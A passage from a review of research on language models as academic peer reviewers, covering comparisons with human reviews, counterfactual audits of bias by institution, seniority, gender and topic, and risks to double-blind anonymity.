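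Many of the models' mistakes came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious. Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

### Two comparisons at medical journals

Rajakumar, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) also compared AI and human reviews of 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open*. The human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

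In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) found instead that editors rated AI reviews of a cardiology journal's submissions higher than human ones. They had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini review 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted and half rejected, and compared the results with the 77 original human reviews. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin, and two experienced editors then scored them from 0 to 2 on seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reviews 11.4. The researchers report that the AI reviews were significantly better on five criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. Their table also marks a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript. Politeness showed no clear difference.

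Zancanaro and colleagues mainly tested whether reviewers' recommendations matched the journal's final decision. The AI reviews agreed with it for 67.5% of papers and the human majority for 71.9%. The study calls the AI reviews "non-inferior" on this basis, but 40 papers are too few to support that. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with the AI being anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The comparison also favours the humans, because editors had read their reviews before deciding. But the models may have had an advantage too, because all 40 papers have since been published and the models could search the web, so they may have found some of them.

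| Study | Papers | AI reviewer | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 22,977 AAAI submissions | GPT-5, in stages | 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members | AI better on six of nine criteria |
| King and Worthington | 124 academic drafts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Choices by GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI preferred in all 132 decided pairs, and in 26 of 30 editors' judgements |
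| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | 82 *Nature*-family papers | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Ratings of single criticisms by 45 scientists | GPT-5.2 ahead of the best-rated human, the others level |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 *BMJ Open* articles | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points raised | Humans better |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 cardiology manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Scores from two blinded editors | AI better on five of seven criteria |

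### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models and how researchers used them. "An AI review" can be anything from a single request to a chatbot to AAAI's chain of checks, and AAAI's planted-error test shows a large difference between the two. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 50 ICLR submissions. GPT-5's scores correlated fairly well with the human reviewers' scores (0.62), while those of two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, had almost no relation to them.

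The comparison also depends on which qualities are scored. The BMJ Open study measured how detailed and varied the points were, which favors human experts who know a field's particular problems. The cardiology editors scored qualities such as balance and conclusiveness, which models do well on because they always list strengths and weaknesses and reach a conclusion. The same model-written reviews can therefore score below human reviews on the BMJ Open criteria and above them on the editors' criteria.

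Review length affects comparisons between models and human reviewers. In Fichtl and colleagues' data, GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and human reviews averaged 454. GPT-5 recovered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, while a single human recovered 27% of those found by other reviewers. When the comparison used equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a human. Reviewers who write more will find more weaknesses, but authors and chairs then have more to read.

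The choice of judge may affect these comparisons most. King and Worthington's strongest result comes from a language model acting as judge, and AI judges can prefer text by other models, even those made by a different company. Rewriting the human reviews in an AI style tests whether the judge prefers AI wording, but not whether it shares the other models' idea of which criticisms are worth making. People who know the paper tend to give AI reviews a smaller lead, or none. The 45 scientists found one model clearly better than the best human and two about level. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors may be biased toward the review that asks for the least work, but at AAAI they preferred the AI reviews anyway.

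The experts' ratings deserve more weight than the AI judge's near-perfect score. Judging by those ratings, current models can write reviews about as useful as good human ones, and sometimes better, at least for finding problems in a paper. Rajakumar and colleagues' result doesn't overturn this, because it covers only ChatGPT and one journal.

### Improving a paper and deciding its fate

Peer review helps authors improve their papers and helps editors decide which ones to publish. Turner argues that King and Worthington's results support using AI for the first job but provide little evidence about the second. In Turner's view, an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal.

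The evidence on scores and recommendations supports that split. For the 50 ICLR submissions that Fichtl and colleagues used, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9. Neither model scored the accepted papers noticeably higher than the rejected ones, so their scores would have given a chair almost no help in choosing. GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, a little over half the 1.53-point gap in the human scores.

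Models can also be too harsh. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Major revision is a common response to a new submission, but these articles had already been through review. Hamroun also planted one serious flaw in each article, and the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. An author's prospects could therefore depend heavily on which model the journal used.

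Even for the first job, replacing human reviews would shift some of the work to authors. Journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review. Li describes an AI review that made more than 30 points about a paper and worries about authors having to respond to each one. AAAI didn't require point-by-point replies to its AI reviews, and Li finds no study that tests AI reviews in a normal journal cycle, with required responses and revisions. Without such a study, nobody knows whether AI reviews would save reviewers more work than they add for authors.

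### Why a better review can still leave a venue biased

A conference's decisions could become less fair even if every AI review were better than the human review it replaced. All the studies above compare reviews of the same paper and then average the results. An average can hide bias, which is a difference in how reviewers treat different groups of papers.

A model could find real flaws in every paper but describe them more severely when the topic is unfamiliar. A judge who compares its review of one such paper with a human's might well prefer the model's, because the flaws are real and the explanation is clear. The judge would not see that the model had described a similar flaw more mildly in a paper on a popular topic. Such a model could get a perfect score in King and Worthington's blind comparison, despite the study's controls.

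Human reviewers have biases too, some probably worse. But their preferences differ, so a paper that one reviewer undervalues may reach another who likes it. A single model brings the same preferences to every paper. Adding a second AI review may not help much, since Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more often than humans do.

AAAI limited the risk of bias by leaving scores out of its AI reviews and keeping all its human reviewers. Its chairs still read the AI reviews when deciding which papers to advance, so biased wording could have influenced them. Removing the human reviewers would remove the people most likely to notice that bias. No individual signs an official AI review or is accountable for it.

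Authors will also adapt to whatever the system rewards. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) compares AI review with the reforms that followed the replication crisis, when many published results failed to hold up in repeat studies. Once journals made useful habits such as preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) general requirements, authors put more effort into displaying rigour and less into theory and exploratory work. Some AAAI respondents also feared that authors would write for the AI's preferences instead of for scientific quality. Such a shift would take several rounds of submissions to appear, so comparing reviews of existing papers can't detect it.

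## Bias for and against authors: institution, seniority, gender

An author can't tell from a harsh review whether the reviewer would have been as harsh with someone else. This kind of bias is easier to detect when the reviewer is a language model, because researchers can give it the same paper under different names and compare the scores. Several teams have done this, and most found that models score a paper slightly higher when its author works at a famous university. The results for gender are much less consistent.

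### Bias, disagreement and leniency

Two careful reviewers often give the same paper different scores, and that alone is not bias. A review score has roughly four parts:

score = merit + leniency + bias + noise

Merit is what a review score should measure. Leniency is an amount the reviewer adds to every paper's score. Bias is an amount that depends on something other than merit, such as where the authors work. Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next.

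If a reviewer adds 0.3 points only when the authors come from a famous university, the ranking of papers shifts in those authors' favour, whereas adding a full point to every paper leaves the ranking unchanged. Random noise can also change the ranking, but it helps and hurts all authors equally often, so it shrinks in an average. If scores for the same paper typically vary by one point, the average of 100 scores varies by only about 0.1. A bias of 0.3 would be noticeable in that average but not in a single review, so researchers need hundreds of comparisons to find it.

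Language models can be very lenient without favouring particular authors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given clear rejections 3.4 points on average, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Changing the author's affiliation made almost no difference. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 7.43 with no author details, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one.

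That is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. An author's affiliation is unlikely to affect a model that can hardly distinguish clear rejections from clear acceptances. The obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about them.

Extreme leniency can also hide a model's bias. In *All Accept, No Reject* (2026), Verma and Landrum had six OpenAI models judge 137 manuscripts. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about 67%, close to the human rate, while the other four accepted more than 98%. When a model accepts nearly everything, its decisions can show almost no difference between groups of authors, even if its scores favour some of them.

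### How human reviewers treat author identity

The best evidence of bias in human reviewers comes from experiments that show the authors' names to some reviewers and hide them from others. In Rebecca Blank's randomised trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, double-blind review significantly lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions (described in Howell, Wang and colleagues, *Prestige over merit*, 2026). Tomkins and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that reviewers who knew the authors' identities favoured established authors and top institutions (cited in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, 2026). In a later experiment by Huber and colleagues, referees rated the same text as more novel, more relevant and clearer when a Nobel laureate had signed it (cited in Popov, *Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026).

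AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) note in *Need or Reputation?* that the size and consistency of prestige bias vary across fields and methods. A 2021 study by Nielsen and colleagues found only weak evidence that reviewers of abstracts favour particular countries or institutions.

Evidence of gender bias in human peer review is mixed. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* cites a 2020 study of ICLR that did find gender bias in acceptances. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) reports no bias in borderline decisions at one venue, but its ethics statement warns against reading this as proof that peer review is fair. Bias could still enter earlier, when reviewers write their reviews or editors reject papers unread, or be too small for the study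 to detect. Studies like this also have to guess authors' gender from their names, and the guesses are less accurate for names from some parts of the world.

Language models are judged against human reviewers, who probably favour prestige to some degree and whose treatment of women authors seems to depend on the venue.

### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit changes one detail, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the score changes. The method comes from research on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) changed only the names on CVs and found that employers responded to some names more than others.

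For a language model, the researcher removes a paper's real authors, adds an invented one and records the score. Then the researcher changes one detail, such as the university, and runs the paper again. The same model has read the same text both times, so merit and leniency cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

score with A − score with B = (bias for A − bias for B) + noise

Repeating this over many papers averages out the noise. Howell and colleagues point out that the method works better on models than on employers. An employer who receives the same CV twice will notice the experiment, but a model that gets each request separately has no memory of the last one.

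Audits can also serve as a safeguard at venues that use models, but they only measure how a model reacts to a detail that somebody has given it. They don't measure how often that happens in real reviewing, or what a human reviewer does with the model's score.

### Nine models and sixteen universities

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, audited nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025. They took twelve papers from each of 21 subfields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each request contained the title, one invented author with an affiliation, the abstract and the full text. They told the model to be extremely selective and to rate the paper from 1 to 10.

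The researchers picked eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including the University of Lagos, the University of Rostock and Savannah State University. They paired each institution with a typical male and a typical female name from its country. Every paper therefore had 16 versions from each group, which gives 256 comparisons.

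They recorded two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the score the model considers most likely, which is also the one a reviewer would normally see. The soft rating uses all the probabilities the model assigns to the possible scores:

soft rating = sum of (each score × its probability)

Suppose a model gives a paper by an author at MIT a 60% probability of scoring 6, 30% of scoring 7 and 10% of scoring 5. The hard rating is the most likely score, 6. The soft rating is the probability-weighted average, 3.6 + 2.1 + 0.5 = 6.2. For an author at Lagos, the probabilities might be 60%, 25% and 15%. The hard rating is still 6, but the soft rating falls to 6.1.

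The table gives the results for rejected papers. Each cell shows the percentages of comparisons in which the strong institution scored higher, the weak one scored higher, and the two tied. The study has no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Hard rating: strong / weak / tie | Soft rating: strong / weak / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5.8 / 1.8 / 92.4 | 67.1 / 29.1 / 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0 / 10.7 / 75.4 | 53.8 / 43.2 / 3.0 |
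| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 / 2.8 / 92.3 | 54.7 / 34.5 / 10.8 |
| Mistral Small | 14.3 / 4.4 / 81.4 | 67.4 / 28.0 / 4.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3 / 10.4 / 74.3 | 54.2 / 43.1 / 2.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9 / 9.7 / 68.4 | 51.8 / 30.8 / 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0 / 0.9 / 95.1 | 60.9 / 25.8 / 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9 / 7.6 / 65.4 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6 / 6.9 / 77.4 | – |

All nine models favoured the strong institutions, on both accepted and rejected papers. But in the hard ratings, ties were by far the most common result. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had the largest gap, gave both versions of a paper the same score about two-thirds of the time.

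The gap between hard and soft ratings is widest for Ministral 8B. On accepted papers, the strong institution won 4.3% of hard comparisons and 68.6% of soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to give neutral final answers without removing the underlying preference. Rounding alone could also produce this pattern, because whole-number scores hide small shifts.

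The soft figures also show the direction of a preference but not its size. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimals, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Ministral's 68.6% win rate therefore means only that it leaned towards strong institutions fairly reliably. Small shifts can still matter in practice because chatbots usually pick among likely answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one, so a slightly lower probability of a 7 leads to slightly fewer 7s.

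To see whether the shifts could change outcomes, the researchers set an acceptance threshold for each model and counted the decisions that flipped when they added an author. With Gemini, adding an author from a weak institution turned 17.5% of accepted papers into rejections. Adding one from a strong institution did the same to 10.3%, which cannot be a penalty for low prestige, so the difference of about seven points is the better estimate of the bias. In the other direction, a strong institution turned 16.7% of rejected papers into acceptances, and a weak one turned 10.3%.

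Some of the "affiliation" effect could be a reaction to the country or to the authors' names. Four of the eight weak institutions are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and none of the strong ones are. The names also change with the country.

The models sometimes mentioned the author's affiliation in their reviews. Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos raised a flag for "potential resource constraints". Another review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." In a few cases, however, QwQ 32B gave the higher score to the author from the lesser-known institution.

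#### Seniority, publication record and gender

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared a senior principal investigator with an undergraduate, keeping the name and university the same. The senior author won 6% to 15% of comparisons in the less sensitive models, such as Ministral 8B, and more than a quarter on accepted papers in Mistral Small, QwQ 32B, Gemini and GPT-4o mini. The undergraduate rarely won. An author with 100 publications at top venues beat one with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons and rarely lost.

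These effects are larger than most of the hard-rating gaps for institutions, but they also come from larger contrasts between authors. Few real comparisons involve an undergraduate with no publications and a professor with a hundred. Most reviewers also never see a publication count on a manuscript, though a model with web access could look one up.

To test for gender bias, the researchers used common English-language names at two institutions, MIT and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Which gender was favoured depended on the model and sometimes on the university. Gemini favoured men on rejected papers from Gondar (19.0% of comparisons, against 13.3% for women) but was even on those from MIT (15.2% against 15.3%). Mistral Small favoured women at Gondar by about two to one, and GPT-4o mini leaned slightly towards women throughout. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training meant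 to reduce social bias can overcorrect. The results do not support a general claim that language models penalise women as authors.

### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

Howell and colleagues instead tested one model on a few papers, with a great deal of repetition. They submitted ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to GPT-4o mini under 40 invented names that signalled gender and race or ethnicity. They paired each name with two prestigious universities (Harvard and Stanford) and two public universities in the same states (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus), so country and region stayed fixed.

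The model played two roles. As editor, it scored the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As reviewer, it scored the paper's quality, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. With 50 repetitions, each of these five requests produced 40 × 4 × 10 × 50 = 80,000 responses with a named author and 500 with no author, for a total of 402,500 across all five.

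In the regression, naming a white man at Harvard or Stanford as the author cut the model's rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. This figure compares a named author with an anonymous one, so it doesn't measure favouritism between named authors. The reduction was only about 0.5 points smaller at the two lower-prestige universities, so the model was also more lenient towards authors there than towards anonymous ones.

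The figure is also uncertain. It depends on 500 anonymous responses, of which about 41 (8.2%) recommended rejection. By a rough calculation, chance could move that rate by about two percentage points either way, which is more than the effect itself. The published standard error is much smaller, at 0.35 points, but it probably understates the uncertainty because it was calculated by grouping responses by author name, which puts all the anonymous ones in a single group.

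The comparison between universities is more reliable because it has tens of thousands of responses on each side. Papers from low-prestige universities received quality scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer, which is less than one point for a paper scoring 85. These papers were also recommended for rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

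#### Which effects survive correction

Anyone who tests enough differences will find some by accident. If a researcher tests 20 differences that don't exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Howell and colleagues ran several groups of 20 to 65 tests, so they applied the Holm correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and tests each in turn. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

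| Effect in GPT-4o mini's responses | Size | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Low prestige, editor's score, social sciences | −1.7% | Yes |
| Low prestige, editor's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | Yes |
| Low prestige, editor's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
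| Low prestige, rejection recommendations, biological sciences | +1.6 points | No |
| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, reviewer's score | −0.6% | Yes |
| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, rejection recommendations | +1.6 points | Yes |
| Black authors at prestigious universities, rejection recommendations | +1.2 points | No |
| Women, editor's score, social sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
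| Black authors, reviewer's score, social sciences | −0.2% | Yes |

The correction matters most for the result on Black authors at prestigious universities. It raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.914, so a paper that skipped it could have reported the result as a finding.

Howell and colleagues compared women with men at low-prestige and prestigious universities, and found that women did worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the prestigious ones. This extra penalty for women is the difference between the two gender gaps, neither of which was significant by itself after correction. They cite a study that found a similar pattern in human decisions, in which affiliation bias in conference admissions did the most harm to women and to scholars from families new to higher education.

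The audit probably understates how much prestige could affect decisions, because all ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal and few of the model's verdicts were close. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist, and perhaps grow, for unpublished work nearer the acceptance threshold. However, the audit tested only ten papers and one small model from 2024, which is a narrow basis for any general claim.

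#### Whether prestige is useful information

Howell and colleagues argue that the model had no good reason to trust a manuscript more because it came from a famous university, since the manuscripts were identical and the university's name gave no information about the work. They also reject the idea that the model was saving scarce space for stronger papers, because it judged each manuscript alone and had no limit on acceptances.

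Their reply is strong for anything a reviewer can check on the page, but less complete for things a reviewer has to take on trust, such as whether the experiments ran as described. The model did not know that the authors were invented, and a real laboratory's record might be evidence on those points. But a double-blind venue has already decided that reviewers should not use this information, so a model that uses it breaks the venue's rule, whether or not its guess is good.

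The model's guesses may also be inaccurate. Howell and colleagues had a related OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% of full-time faculty in the United States. It also made tenure far more common at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. This fits the idea that models absorb exaggerated assumptions about academic careers, but the researchers used different models for the CVs and the reviews.

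### Stronger and weaker results in other fields

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had several models rate more than 1,000 economics papers. According to Howell and colleagues' summary of the study, the models distinguished good papers from weak ones, but they rated the same paper higher when it carried the name of a prominent male economist or an elite institution than when it carried no name.

Medical studies have found less bias. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, gave five open-weight models 200 transplantation papers with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none, and asked them to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each paper came from. Affiliation had almost no effect on the guesses. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was about 0.10 or less for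 every model.

This is a weak test of bias, because the models were poor at the task. They chose the right quarter at most 35% of the time, when random guessing would get 25%, and mostly chose the middle two quarters. The "less prestigious" affiliation was the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known centre for medical research, so the contrast may have been too mild to have much effect.

The same paper describes an earlier study by von Wedel and colleagues, who paired 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject them. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7% between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, compared with 12.5% in earlier reports on human reviewers. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the people and the model judged different work under different conditions. None of these audits had people and models judge the same papers under the same invented names, so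 we don't yet know which is more biased.

### Audits of newer models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier, and a few from early 2025. Reviewers now use much stronger models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to reviews written today. It is unclear whether the newer models show the same tendency.

There is some evidence that this bias lasted into the models of 2025. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 on 100 ICLR 2025 papers and found that calling the source a world-leading lab raised scores by an average of 0.25 points out of 10, while calling it a lesser-known institution lowered them by 0.72. Those are large shifts, although a sentence about the lab's standing is a much more explicit cue than a university's name on a title page. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts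 scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) also found that adding invented CVs or the names of famous authors to abstracts changed their scores.

Larger models may also favour people who appear disadvantaged. AlDahoul and colleagues had models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, mainly when that person's country was poor. Two small open-weight models preferred the Global North. These preferences may not carry over to quality scores, because choosing whom to help is a different task from judging a paper. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that newer models simply have a weaker version of the old bias.

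Popov's audit, from November 2026, is the only one here to cover the current generation of models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov gave them four of his own texts and asked them to score the writing quality from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which was either neutral or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. He repeated each combination 152 times, which produced 10,944 scores.

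A label usually changed scores by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 points. On average, Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" about 0.05 points below "Sergey", and GPT scored the two equally. The effects were larger on some single documents. Gemini scored "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on an exam answer and 0.35 points below on a book extract.

These document-specific effects are neither simply bias nor noise. They are repeatable, but their direction varies between papers, so they nearly disappear when averaged. When Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models, they made up roughly 37% of the variation due to labels for GPT and Gemini, and 82% for Claude. An audit that reports only the average gap between two groups would therefore miss most of Claude's reaction to names, even though the author of the book extract would still be affected.

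Popov tested judgments of writing quality, not peer review, included no university affiliations and asked only for a numerical score. In a small test with Claude, the effects also changed when the model opened an uploaded file instead of reading the text in the request. No published audit appears to have had the models of late 2026 review full papers attributed to different universities. Such an audit would settle how much of the older findings still holds.

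### Whether hiding the names is enough

All the audits depend on showing the model something about the author, so Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding. The model receives only the text that the software sends, so a venue that runs its own model can verify that the text contains no names. Telling the model to ignore names is less reliable. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which instructions to be fair had only superficial or unstable effects.

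A venue's blinding doesn't always hide authors' identities from a language model. At a single-blind journal, a reviewer who uploads the manuscript to a model against the publisher's rules also uploads the title page, with the authors' names and institutions.

A model may be able to identify who wrote a blinded paper. While preparing their audit, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after its training data ended, but the model had learned the titles and authors from earlier versions and press coverage. Howell and colleagues do not say explicitly that the names had already been removed from the manuscripts. But the model evidently worked from the titles and abstracts, because it could no longer identify anyone after the researchers altered them.

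The six-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample of papers in a prominent journal, several of which had attracted media attention. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested the wider claim on papers published after the models were trained. Using only titles and abstracts, models narrowed the candidates to a few plausible authors more efficiently than people did. Human reviewers also often recognise senior authors in their own field despite blinding, but a model may recognise authors in every field.

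A model with a search tool can identify authors more easily, because many post their papers on arXiv under their own names before or during review. AAAI instructs its reviewing system to ignore preprints, which should reduce the risk if the model follows the instruction. Altering titles and abstracts worked for Howell and colleagues, but a venue that did the same would have its model review a different text from the one the authors wrote.

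A model that recognises an author may not favour that author. Howell and colleagues measured bias only after making the papers unrecognisable and adding invented names, and Gloire and Mitra studied author identification. Neither team measured whether a model changes its score when it works out the author for itself. If it does, blinding will protect authors unevenly, because models will most easily recognise well-known groups whose preprints circulate widely. A double-blind venue could in effect become single-blind for those groups only.

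## Bias by topic, venue and writing style

Double-blind review hides the authors' names, but it can't remove bias based on a paper's subject, the journals it cites or its writing style, because reviewers have to see all of these to do their job. Such preferences are also harder to judge than a preference for famous universities, because some are reasonable. A conference may want certain kinds of work more than others, and clear writing is a merit.

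A practical test of a reviewer's preference is whether a venue would print it in its instructions to reviewers. Most venues would print "prefer claims with strong evidence", but none would print "prefer papers with good news". Other cases are harder to judge. One paper might show that a popular safety method for chatbots fails in several languages but offer no fix. Another might propose a new way to train models but test it on only two small datasets. Human reviewers could fairly disagree about both, so it matters whether a language model tends to favor or reject such papers.

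### Research on risks and failures

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, simulated a conference to see which papers a model would reject. They took 100 ICLR submissions, ten from each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a counterpart to each using the same keywords. GPT-5.5 then played three reviewers and a chair. The reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 and scored it again after reading a simulated rebuttal, and the chair added a seventh score. The simulated conference accepted papers that averaged 6 or more and sent the rest back for revision, for up to six rounds. In a test on 100 real submissions, half of them accepted, GPT-5.5's decisions matched the conference's for 80%.

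Every model-written paper was eventually accepted, but some human-written papers never were, and most of those dealt with model failures, unfairness or ways around a model's safety training. Yet ICLR's human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several. Li and colleagues then paired papers on such limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the limitation papers 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower.

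The weak point is that the researchers identified the "limitation-oriented" category only after the last round, by looking at the human papers that still scored badly. It was not one of the ten topics they sampled, such as reasoning, code generation and image generation. A group chosen partly for its low scores will score below almost any control group, so matching on human scores doesn't fully solve the problem.

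Li and colleagues also searched abstracts for negative keywords, a method that doesn't depend on the scores. Their list includes "bias", "risk" and "stereotypes", but also "gap", "challenging" and "sparsity", which are common in ordinary method papers. They describe the search as a broad check and don't base their findings on it alone.

The low scores also lasted longer with some models than with others. Under GPT-5.5, the average for the limitation papers started at 5.00 and never rose above it. Under Gemini, it started at 5.70, reached 6.10 after the fourth revision, then fell to 5.75. Gemini was close to accepting these papers throughout.

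Other evidence points the opposite way. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, GPT-5-mini rated 991 ICLR 2023 papers. Its scores exceeded the human ones by a wider margin in "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", where much fairness and safety work goes, than in general machine learning. But it also inflated scores most for papers that human reviewers rated poorly, so a track with many weak papers would look favoured whatever its topic.

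*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) tests for topic bias without needing to know how good each paper is. Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, scored the same 73,489 published articles from 15 health and life science journals, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. An article's quality doesn't depend on which model scores it, so if the models' scores differ systematically on a topic, at least one model is biased. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research, for example, but the method can't show which model is biased.

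GPT-OSS tended to give high scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to surveys and studies of patients or students. The word "questionnaire" appeared in 5.3% of the articles that scored below the median and 1.8% of those above it. Thelwall had no human scores for these articles, so the difference could reflect bias or a real difference in quality. Human experts in the UK's 2021 assessment also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research, so a model could learn this tendency from people.

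Li and colleagues print simulated reviews that show the kind of criticism a paper like the risk paper might face. The reviews concern a study of how unfair language models are when they make predictions from tables of data. One simulated reviewer objected that the study "does not propose novel techniques or strategies for bias mitigation". Another wrote that its findings mostly confirmed existing knowledge. The second objection is fair if true. The first faults the study for not solving the problem it reports, and few venues would publish a rule that anyone who reports a problem must also fix it.

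Li and colleagues suspect that training models to respond positively makes them penalise papers that dwell on harm. As negative keywords became more frequent, scores fell for human-written papers but rose for LLM-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout. If tone explains the difference, presenting the same findings more cheerfully would raise a risk paper's score, which would be bias. Li and colleagues did not test this by giving the models the same paper in two tones.

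### Rigour, novelty and clarity

A model can also favour some papers by giving some qualities more weight. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* compared GPT-5-mini's reviews with the human reviews of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The researchers reduced every strength and weakness to a short label and sorted the labels into eight themes. The table gives the shares they discuss.

| Theme | Type of comment | Human reviews | GPT-5-mini reviews |
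|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | Strengths | 29% | 40% |
| Novelty | Strengths | 29% | 17% |
| Clarity of presentation | Strengths | 15% | 5% |
| Technical implementation | Strengths | 11% | 16% |
| Clarity of presentation | Weaknesses | 24% | 5% |
| Technical implementation | Weaknesses | 24% | 31% |
| Theoretical analysis | Weaknesses | 16% | 19% |

The model praised rigorous experiments more often than people did, and novelty and clarity less often. It also rarely complained about unclear writing. The researchers suggest that a model can follow badly written text more easily than a person can. If so, it would miss a problem that human readers will have.

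Studies have fairly consistently found that human reviewers criticise a lack of novelty more than models do. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that earlier models largely overlooked novelty when they listed a paper's weaknesses, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that newer models still criticise a lack of novelty less than human reviewers do. However, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that both people and models frequently raised the issue in reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The clearest differences in that study were that models complained more about missing comparisons with other methods and people more about computing costs.

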